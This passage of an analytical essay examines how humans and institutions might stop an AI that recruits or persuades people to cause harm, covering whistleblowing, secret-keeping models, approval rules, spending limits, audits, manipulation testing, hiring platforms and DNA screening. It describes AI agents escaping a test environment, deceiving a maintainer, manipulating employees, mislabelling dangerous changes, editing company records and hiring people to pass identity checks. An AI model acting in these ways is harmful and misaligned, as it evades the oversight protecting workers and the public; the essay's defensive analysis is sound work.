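*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives several examples of people who reported wrongdoing and got nowhere for years. Starting in 1932, US Public Health Service doctors observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without properly treating them or telling them what they had. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, tried repeatedly to expose the study before he succeeded in 1972. Another group, which included employees of the service, sent an editorial about the study to two leading newspapers, but nothing happened. Thomas Drake, who worked at the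 National Security Agency, warned Congress about the agency's surveillance and later went to a reporter, and the government prosecuted him.

Hagen thinks that Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013, where Drake and others had failed, because he brought proof. Someone who gets a written request from an AI can save the conversation as a kind of proof, but anybody can fake a chat log. A police officer who hears that a chatbot is plotting something may also be more concerned about the caller's mental health than about the report.

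People who report wrongdoing also often suffer for it. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden argues that we should expect someone to expose a plot when that person has much to gain and little to lose. But employees who speak up can lose a lot. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These were major scandals, so the typical employee who reports something probably fares better. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2018 survey of American workers, 44% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation.

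In the same survey, 69% of workers who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, compared with the 9% of students who reported the experimenter. Part of the gap may be because informally telling a supervisor counts as reporting in the survey. Workers may also remember acting more bravely than they did.

An AI that writes to a stranger has very little power over them, and the stranger risks little by reporting it, so *s* should be relatively high. It should be lower for someone who loves a chatbot and fears that its developer will switch it off. It may be lowest for employees whose instructions come through a manager, since they would have to report their own employer. Whistleblower laws can reduce the risk to these employees, but not the awkwardness of continuing to work there.

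### How long a secret can last

The recruitment formula stops applying once the places are full, but people who have joined can still talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes models this later risk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He assumes that *N* people know a secret and that each has a small chance *p* of leaking it in any given year, on purpose or by accident. The yearly rate of exposure is then φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is *L* = 1 − exp(−φ*t*).

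He estimated *p* from three real cases, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each became public.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a group can have only about 2,500 members if it wants to keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure, or 1,250 for ten years. Grimes wanted to show that nobody could have faked the Moon landings, which by his count would have required 411,000 NASA employees to stay silent. He deliberately chose figures that favoured the conspirators.

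An AI's helpers might be a much smaller group. For a dozen people keeping a secret for six years, roughly as in Aum's inner circle, the chance of exposure is 0.03% at the lowest leak rate and about 2% at the FBI rate. So although the model makes a faked Moon landing look absurd, it gives almost no reason to expect that a dozen determined people would be exposed.

These figures also depend heavily on who we count as knowing the secret. The 30,000 people in the surveillance case are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme, as Grimes acknowledges. The 500 in the FBI case are its entire forensic staff, but only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the leak rate was about 18 times higher, and the dozen people would have a 26% chance of being exposed over six years.

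Hagen makes this criticism and adds that all three secrets came out, so we can't infer from them how many others never did. He also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three men who exposed these secrets was part of the wrongdoing. Snowden discovered the surveillance, Buxtun heard about the syphilis study through his job, and the chemist Frederic Whitehurst uncovered bad science he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that all three at least worked inside or for the institutions concerned. This seems right, and it suggests that a company's best protection may be the employees whom nobody tries to recruit into the wrongdoing.

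Another of Hagen's objections is less convincing. Grimes dates the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when doctors withheld penicillin from the men in the study, but the doctors had been deceiving them since 1932. Hagen argues that thousands of people kept the secret for 40 years, which disproves any claim that such secrets can't last. But on Grimes's own figures, a group that size has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so a single case doesn't refute him. More troublingly, the doctors published their results in medical journals the whole time. Many readers could have objected, but for decades hardly any did, so a harmful project can last a long time without secrecy if the people who see it think it is normal.

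In the 2016 equation, the calculated chance that a secret has already come out can also fall when people who know it die, even though a published secret stays published. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, instead adds up the risk over time and lets the number of people who know the secret increase. That version better fits an AI that keeps recruiting people, but it still relies on the same leak rate.

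### Employees as a brake

Staff at AI companies might also refuse or speak out. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who work at companies building the most advanced models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day, the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the whole industry. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

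The letter shows that many people who build AI will warn about it publicly under their own names. It is weak evidence that they would defy their employers, because nobody refused to do any work and the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder points out that the signatories didn't call for a pause and disagree about what should happen.

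Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed another letter, urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it may use their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This letter conflicted more directly with their employers' commercial interests, as both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time. Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when the company let a contract to analyse drone footage expire after thousands protested and about a dozen resigned.

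Employees can use their power to stop a dangerous project, but they can also use it to overrule the people whose job is to stop one. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. People still dispute whether the board was right.

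All of these cases were public disputes about what a company should do. An employee who gets a private request from an AI doesn't have the support of a group of colleagues and may not know whether anyone else got the same message. The letters might still help, because an employee who has seen 1,200 colleagues openly discuss the dangers has less reason to fear looking foolish.

### Incompetence and delay

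A plan with enough willing helpers can still fail if they do the work badly. If a plan needs all ten helpers to do their jobs properly, and each does so 90% of the time, it works only 35% of the time. If the AI has a 21% chance of recruiting those helpers, its overall chance of success is about 7%. If only 1% of people report, the overall chance is 25%.

Incompetence stops harm even when nobody has scruples, as Aum's failed attacks showed. But a group can try again if nobody noticed its failure, whereas a report that the police act on usually stops the group. Incompetence therefore mostly delays harm, and someone has to intervene during the delay. If the same ten helpers could try five times, and learned nothing between attempts, they would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. They would probably learn something, so the true figure could be higher.

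Delay harms a plan more than the recruitment formula implies. To fill ten places, the AI had to ask about 33 people, and the 23 who quietly said no still know about the plan and might mention it to a friend. If each of the 33 has a 1% chance of talking in any year, the chance that the plan stays secret is 72% over one year but only 37% over three.

The people who should intervene also make mistakes, which can let a clumsy plan survive. Health officials in Oregon blamed restaurant staff for the Rajneesh poisonings, and the Japanese police investigated a victim after the attack in Matsumoto.

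Better technology will probably reduce the helpers' mistakes first. A company has good reason to use reliable software instead of a clerk who mixes up orders. But that clerk may also have been the only person who would ask why the company was suddenly buying so much of one chemical.

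## Safeguards inside the companies that act on AI output

If software replaces a clerk who asked questions, the company can give someone else that job. Most internal safeguards work similarly, by influencing the recipient's decision whether to act on the AI's output. Some require a particular person to stop and check, and others make it safer for anyone to object. Limits on the AI's spending and contacts work earlier, because they can keep the output from reaching a recipient at all.

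### Approval

A manager at a food wholesaler who reviews 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The company could instead require approval only for changes that might hurt someone, such as those that put weight at height, move something toxic or shorten a driver's rest. If 12 of the 400 meet that test, the manager has 40 minutes for each. A plan to put tinned tomatoes on the top shelves would be one of the 12 because it puts weight at height, even though it looks ordinary.

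Software carries out the other 388 unchecked. If the AI does the sorting, a dangerous change that it labels harmless never reaches the manager. It is safer for someone who knows the warehouse to write the list of dangerous changes and for ordinary software to apply it.

Naming one person who must answer for each dangerous change probably helps, provided the company holds them to the right standard. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated cockpit were misled by the computer's mistakes less often when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A wholesaler that judges its manager by how fast the queue clears shouldn't expect the same benefit. Naming someone also fails if that person can't really refuse the change. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple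 zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

A second approver should catch much of what the first one misses. If each overlooks 30% of harmful changes and they work independently, only 9% get past both. But if the second approver checks properly only half the time and otherwise trusts the first, about 20% get through.

A second person's check may add little if the first person has told them what to expect. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) is an observational study of nurses giving medicine to children in hospital. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. In more than 90% of these checks, the first nurse told the second what to expect, and only about 1% of the checks were independent. The prompted checks had no detectable effect on errors. Nurses who double-checked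 when no rule required it did make fewer errors, perhaps because they asked for help when they had a real doubt. In a separate study by Skitka and colleagues, pairs also did no better than individuals in a simulated cockpit. When two people at a company must approve an AI's output, the second should therefore reach a decision before seeing the first one's. This takes more time, and a busy company is likely to skip it.

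A check that works for the people who introduce it can also become a formality when others are required to use it. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals adopted a short safety checklist for staff to read aloud. When Ontario required hospitals to use such checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths in 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. But Ontario staff may also have treated the checklist as a formality. Although their hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, a ticked form doesn't prove that anyone read it aloud.

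A company can test whether its reviewers catch bad proposals by planting some and counting how many they stop. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. Reviewers miss harmful proposals partly because they are rare, and planting bad ones means reviewers see them more often. This seems to me the most useful addition a company could make to an approval rule, although reviewers may learn to recognise the planted proposals.

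Reviewers also need facts that the AI did not supply. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a suspicious request for secret payments. He joined a video call to check, saw what appeared to be his colleagues, and sent about $25 million to fraudsters who had faked them all. That July, a Ferrari executive got a call in what sounded like his chief executive's voice. He asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

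People planned both frauds, but the same precaution works against an AI. The Arup employee checked the request through a channel that the fraudsters had provided, while the Ferrari executive relied on something only the real person would know. The warehouse manager could send someone to read the load limit on the shelf. Independent checks get harder as a company puts more of its records in software that the AI can edit, because a manager who looks up the load limit in the database may find a figure that the AI entered.

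### Limits and records

Limits on spending and contacts don't need anyone's attention if software enforces them. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders from exceeding it. Before trading began, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

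A spending limit that exists only in an agent's instructions is weak, because the agent may misread or ignore it. The company's bank can enforce a limit more reliably. The limit should cover total spending as well as each purchase, because an agent limited to $500 per order can still spend $19,600 by placing 40 orders of $490.

A network-enforced rule that an agent may write only to approved contacts would have kept the agent in AISI's test from reaching the maintainer it tried to deceive. But the same rule would have prevented Luna from interviewing strangers for jobs in its shop. Companies buy agents to save work, so they will be tempted to loosen any limit that people keep having to override.

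Records showing that an instruction came from an AI can help the recipient decide whether to question it. But a label alone probably has little effect, judging by the die-rolling experiment on dishonest advice. And if every document in a company is labeled "prepared with AI", a forklift driver can't use the label to decide which instructions to doubt.

Keeping the conditions attached to a work order is more useful than linking it to the original analysis. A work order that read "Tinned tomatoes to aisle 6, top level, only if the beams hold 1,200 kg" would tell the driver what to check. A link would let an investigator see who removed a condition, but by then someone may have been hurt.

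### Refusing and reporting

Approval rules do little to help an employee who thinks the approving manager is wrong. That employee can report the problem or refuse to act, and is more likely to do either if the company can't punish them for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay about Cortés, worked at OpenAI until 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws would have given him little help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

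California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act, and the US Congress has been considering a broader bill.

| | California SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | staff of companies developing the most advanced models; for dangers that break no law, only those who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | current and former staff, contractors, trainees and job applicants | current and former employees and contractors of almost any business |
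| What they may report | breaches of SB 53 and dangers from catastrophic risk | breaches of the AI Act | breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | the employer or a public authority; the public in some cases | regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |

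The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear which jobs make someone a "covered employee". Legislators removed contractors from the bill's coverage before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that such late changes weakened the law. The people who refilled the fridge for Claudius in Anthropic's office, for example, worked for Andon Labs, so the law would probably not protect them as Anthropic's staff.

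SB 53 is also poorly suited to human-mediated harm. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The listed incidents include conduct by a model that would be murder or assault if a human did it, but only with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A company whose manager pressed "approve" 400 times a day could argue that he was supervising. A court might reject that argument, but an employee deciding whether to report can't be sure it would.

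Large developers in California must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must send those employees monthly updates, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An Illinois law of July 2026, SB 315, requires a similar channel and also lets employees use the state attorney general's hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

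The EU rules cover more people and more kinds of company. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and may go public if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. The main weakness is that they are protected only if there is a breach or they have reasonable grounds to suspect one. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law.

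The proposed American act would do most for people outside AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays someone for work, so it should cover the forklift driver and the haulage firm's drivers, although The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as protecting people who work for AI companies. An employee punished for reporting could get their job back with twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill also uses a rule from aviation law that makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then give clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

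The bill protects people who provide information, but has no clause for those who refuse to act. Refusing stops the act at once, while a report may take months to have any effect. Congress has already protected refusal in a road haulage law, which lets drivers refuse to drive when doing so would break safety rules, including those on tiredness. A similar clause for AI could protect an employee who declines a dangerous instruction until someone with relevant knowledge has checked it. Employers would object that staff could use the clause to avoid unwelcome work, so it would probably need to require a reasonable belief that someone could get hurt.

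The bill also offers no reward for reporting, though rewards seem to encourage it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. This incentive would be hard to copy for AI accidents, which may leave no stolen money to share.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the act in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500. The House version had been in committee since May 2025, but the committee hadn't met to amend and vote on it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.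 Supporters will have at least one new ally in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protection among his proposals.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outsiders can look for problems that employees are afraid to report or no longer notice. Audits of AI developers may lead them to fix a model before it produces a dangerous output, but they don't directly change how a haulage firm or warehouse acts on AI output.

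Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year to examine whether they comply with SB 315 and whether their internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person can't sue under it.

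The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement makes audits less reliable. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors hired by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois could copy much of this system, but repeating the measurements would be harder because no instrument measures whether a company's approvals are real.

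Federal law may replace the Illinois audits before they start. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have independent organisations review developers, but it would also override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed overriding only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed by December.

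Companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
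2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. It also has no common auditor or agreed way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply. But its companies have now made a public promise, and it reaches a board committee that might otherwise hear only from management. The accord names risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An agent that persuades an employee to act would be covered only by the general commitment to monitor whether models behave as intended.

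Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could watch staff approve an agent's actions during routine work, whereas an annual auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared. But the company can restrict access or end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevents this.

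Inspectors who work alongside the people they inspect may also start to share their views. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators in New York stationed staff inside large banks. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the regulators' work in 2009, found that they had often deferred to the banks. The US nuclear regulator tries to prevent this by keeping inspectors at a power plant for no more than seven years. Evaluators at AI companies could rotate too, though a company changes faster than a power plant and each new evaluator would need months to understand it.

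### Testing how well a model manipulates people

A developer can test how persuasive a model is before releasing it, and restrict it if the result is alarming. This would protect even customers who have no safeguards of their own. Google DeepMind, the EU and OpenAI have made different choices about this approach.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of ability that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A formal level helps because somebody has to measure the ability and decide what to do about it. But this level has no numerical threshold, and the company itself judges whether a model has reached it.

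Manipulation is also difficult to measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments in which 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, money or health. The model could change what people believed and did in the experiments when it was instructed to manipulate them. However, how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked. A test that only counts such tactics in transcripts could therefore pass a dangerous model.

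The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act, so the assessment has more force than a company's own policy, which the company can change. The code's description of harmful manipulation concentrates on large populations and decision-makers with a lot at stake, such as voters and ministers. A boiler technician belongs to neither group, so a developer could meet all the code's requirements without learning how easily its model could persuade a technician to choose a dangerous setting.

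OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The category's top level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as medium risk, just above the cutoff for low. In April 2025 it stopped tracking the category and said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new framework, a tracked risk must be, among other things, measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

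There is a reasonable case for this choice. Persuasion usually works slowly, its effects tend to fade, and other people can argue back. A framework with fewer categories may also get more attention from the people who apply it. The old tests were also not very informative, since one of them had a model try to persuade another model to give up money.

But this reasoning fits political opinions much better than a single act. If a chatbot persuades an employee to open a valve, the employee can do irreversible harm in a minute, long before the effect of the persuasion fades. A ban on political campaigning also does nothing about an agent that deceives people on its own initiative. Dropping the category was probably a mistake for harm through people, even though the old version needed better tests.

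OpenAI's own framework no longer tracks persuasion, but the company signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation. In October 2025 it also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for models. Emotional reliance is one way users come to do favours for a chatbot.

None of these tests measures how often a model can get someone to do something risky at work. Researchers can't ask participants to commit real crimes, but they could stage an office in which an AI asks a temporary worker to skip a fake safety check that the worker believes is real. Bocchiaro and colleagues did something similar with their unethical request to students, and told them the truth afterwards.

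### When the leaders share the conviction

Most of these safeguards work only if the company's leaders want them to. The Guardian's Office was itself meant to protect Scientology. In Aum Shinrikyo, no senior follower objected to hiding the first death, so requiring a second approver would not have prevented the cover-up.

Company leaders who believed that an AI should be in charge could keep safeguards on paper while making them ineffective. They could appoint approvers who share that belief, raise the AI's spending limit and praise managers who clear approval requests quickly. They might sincerely describe these changes as trusting the AI's better judgment.

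Internal reporting channels help less in such a company. In California, officers and directors receive a summary of reports at least every quarter, except those whom a report accuses. That exception protects an employee from one corrupt director, but not from a board that agrees with him. Similarly, Illinois requires that auditors have no financial conflicts, but an auditor who owns no shares in the company may still admire its mission.

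People outside a board can also force it to reverse a decision, as OpenAI's staff did when they got Sam Altman reinstated. In September 2026, under an accord with President Trump, Nvidia promised to have a board committee oversee its AI safety controls. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in a scandal unconnected with the accord. He was back in the job by 23 November, after Trump and his vice president pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues.

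The checks most likely to survive are those that company leaders can't remove. Under SB 53, employees can report concerns to an attorney general, and a contract that forbids this is unlawful, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Outsiders can also watch for a company dismantling its own rules, because SB 315 requires large developers to publish any important change to their safety framework within 30 days and give a reason for it, according to Skadden.

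Both laws apply to companies that develop advanced models. A haulage firm whose owner trusts an AI completely would probably have no outside auditor, independent directors or safety framework to publish. Unless Congress passes something like Grassley's bill, a driver there who thinks the owner has stopped making decisions would have to rely on general employment and road safety laws, which were not written for this situation.

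## Controls outside the company: platforms, suppliers and the law

When a company's owner does whatever an AI recommends, outsiders may be the only people who can prevent harm. A hiring website can refuse to post a job, a bank can block a payment, and a supplier can decline to ship something dangerous. They can do this even if the worker is willing or doesn't know what the job is for. Courts act later, but the prospect of a lawsuit or prosecution can change what people do beforehand.

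### Who is behind the agent?

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. A hiring platform could likewise require whoever connects an agent to prove their identity once, and could attach that identity to every job the agent posts. Taskers would not need to see the name, but the police could get it with a court order. Krook discusses similar schemes for tying each agent's actions to a person. Such schemes would help most when the user is otherwise anonymous.

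The process described on RentAHuman's homepage requires less than this. Customers state the task, the place and the proof they want, and the site advises them to check a worker's verification before choosing. The page doesn't describe a similar check on customers. In March 2026 a verified account cost $9.99 a month, according to Becher. Soon after the site launched, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found no mention of insurance or worker protection on it.

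The site did turn some people away. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes signing up as a worker and learning that paid jobs were not available in Iran. Sanctions may explain this, but the lawyer argues that such filters often block far more than sanctions law requires. Identity checks on customers could easily have the same fault, shutting out people whose identity documents a foreign company doesn't recognise.

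JURIST also raises the question of who the other party to the contract is when an agent hires someone, and warns that a platform might use its terms to disclaim responsibility for what agents post. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for small online jobs, has a clear rule on the first point. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* makes users responsible for any script or automation tool they use, and under its *Participation Agreement* even automated access to the site counts as accepting the terms. A hiring site for agents could copy both rules, but they would do little for an unpaid tasker if the site doesn't know who the user is.

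Identity checks also have a weakness specific to hiring sites, because an agent that can hire people can hire someone to pass the check for it. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found five listings that paid people to register with financial or cryptocurrency services through referral links, which included passing an identity check. If an agent hired someone to pass its check, the platform would have the name of a real person who doesn't control the account, though the police could question that person.

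Payment companies can provide a second check because they keep their own records of who is paying. Of the 303 listings in February, 290 offered pay in dollars or euros and 13 in cryptocurrency. This suggests that most customers were not trying to avoid the ordinary financial system, although the currency in a listing doesn't prove how the money moved.

Taskers could do more if they knew who had set the task, but they can't rely on the site's labels to find out. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to disclose the type of customer, warn workers about risky kinds of job, and stop customers from closing a job without either paying or formally rejecting the people who did it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An agent that messages a tasker in Europe should fall under this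 rule, but it is less clear whether a listing on a website counts as direct interaction.

A tasker who knows that the customer is an AI still doesn't know what the errand is for, and AI labels made no difference in the die-rolling experiment. A platform could also ask customers to state the errand's purpose. They could lie, but a false statement would help to clear the tasker and incriminate whoever wrote it.

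### Connecting the errands

JURIST gives an example of a split job that should worry a platform. A user tells an agent to find out everything about somebody's daily routine. The agent pays one tasker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car is parked at a third address at night.

No tasker sees the whole routine, but a platform that links its records could. It could connect a customer's accounts through verified identities and payment cards, which are harder to get several of than accounts. It could also compare the people and places that jobs concern, which would show that three apparently unrelated customers had all asked about the same woman.

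Harmless projects produce the same patterns. Suppose a platform handles a million groups of linked jobs a year, ten of which belong to harmful plans. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 200 of the others would raise about 5,000 false alarms, more than 550 for every harmful plan it catches. At ten minutes each, one employee could review them in less than half a year, so the platform could afford it. The burden would be greater for customers, such as estate agents, journalists and people planning surprise parties, who would have to explain themselves to a stranger.

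Linked records are also dangerous to keep, because a database that shows who has been asking about whom would be useful to a stalker or a repressive government. Platforms could require a court order for access and delete the records after some months, but they might then miss a plan that unfolded slowly. They would also miss a customer who spread the errands across several platforms, unless they shared their records with each other, which would make any leak worse.

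Screening individual listings burdens ordinary users less. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any listing that moves the conversation to an outside messaging service, and applied them to the February listings. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of the 52 was harmless.

That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after reading and classifying the same listings. A fair test would use new listings. The rules are also aimed at low-budget fraud. One rule, for listings that offer many people very little money, accounts for 35 of the 52 flags. None of the rules is designed to detect jobs that involve gathering information about a person or a building, so they would do little to stop the errands in JURIST's example.

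### Checking what people buy

Suppliers of dangerous goods can spot misuse more easily than hiring platforms, because a product can be suspicious even when the errand to collect it seems ordinary. Synthetic DNA is the best-developed example. Laboratories order it from specialist companies by sending the genetic sequence they want. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin.

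A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each genetic sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, while staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer about the work. The company can then refuse the order or alert the authorities, and it keeps a record either way.

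Screening does not depend on who or what planned the order. The sequence is the same whether a scientist chose it, a chatbot suggested it to a believer, or an agent had an unwitting technician submit it, so the screener does not have to work out whether an AI has aims or the technician has been deceived.

Suppliers need to check both the customer and the sequence. The Rajneesh commune's clinic had a state licence, so a check on the customer alone would have found nothing odd. Vaccine researchers and poisoners may want the same material, so suppliers can't tell them apart by the sequence alone.

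Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. The position in each place rests on these measures:

- **United States.** A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. It never bound buyers who use private money. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen.
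- **United Kingdom.** The government published guidance in October 2024 on screening orders and customers. Following it is voluntary.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. A proposal of this kind binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on it.

Many gene synthesis suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised to do so and say they represent about 80% of the market. A buyer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen, so screening may stop less than 80% of dangerous orders. A law requiring screening would matter most for the suppliers that have not volunteered to do it.

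Suppliers' records, like those of hiring platforms, aren't linked, so each company sees only the orders it receives. Their screening software also has to keep up with AI. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers worked with suppliers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. They made none of the redesigned toxins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

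The same approach works for some other goods. EU law restricts sales to the public of certain chemicals that people could use to make explosives, and requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. But it can't work for everything. The pallet that brought down the warehouse shelf held only tinned tomatoes, and nobody could screen sales of those.

### Who answers for the harm?

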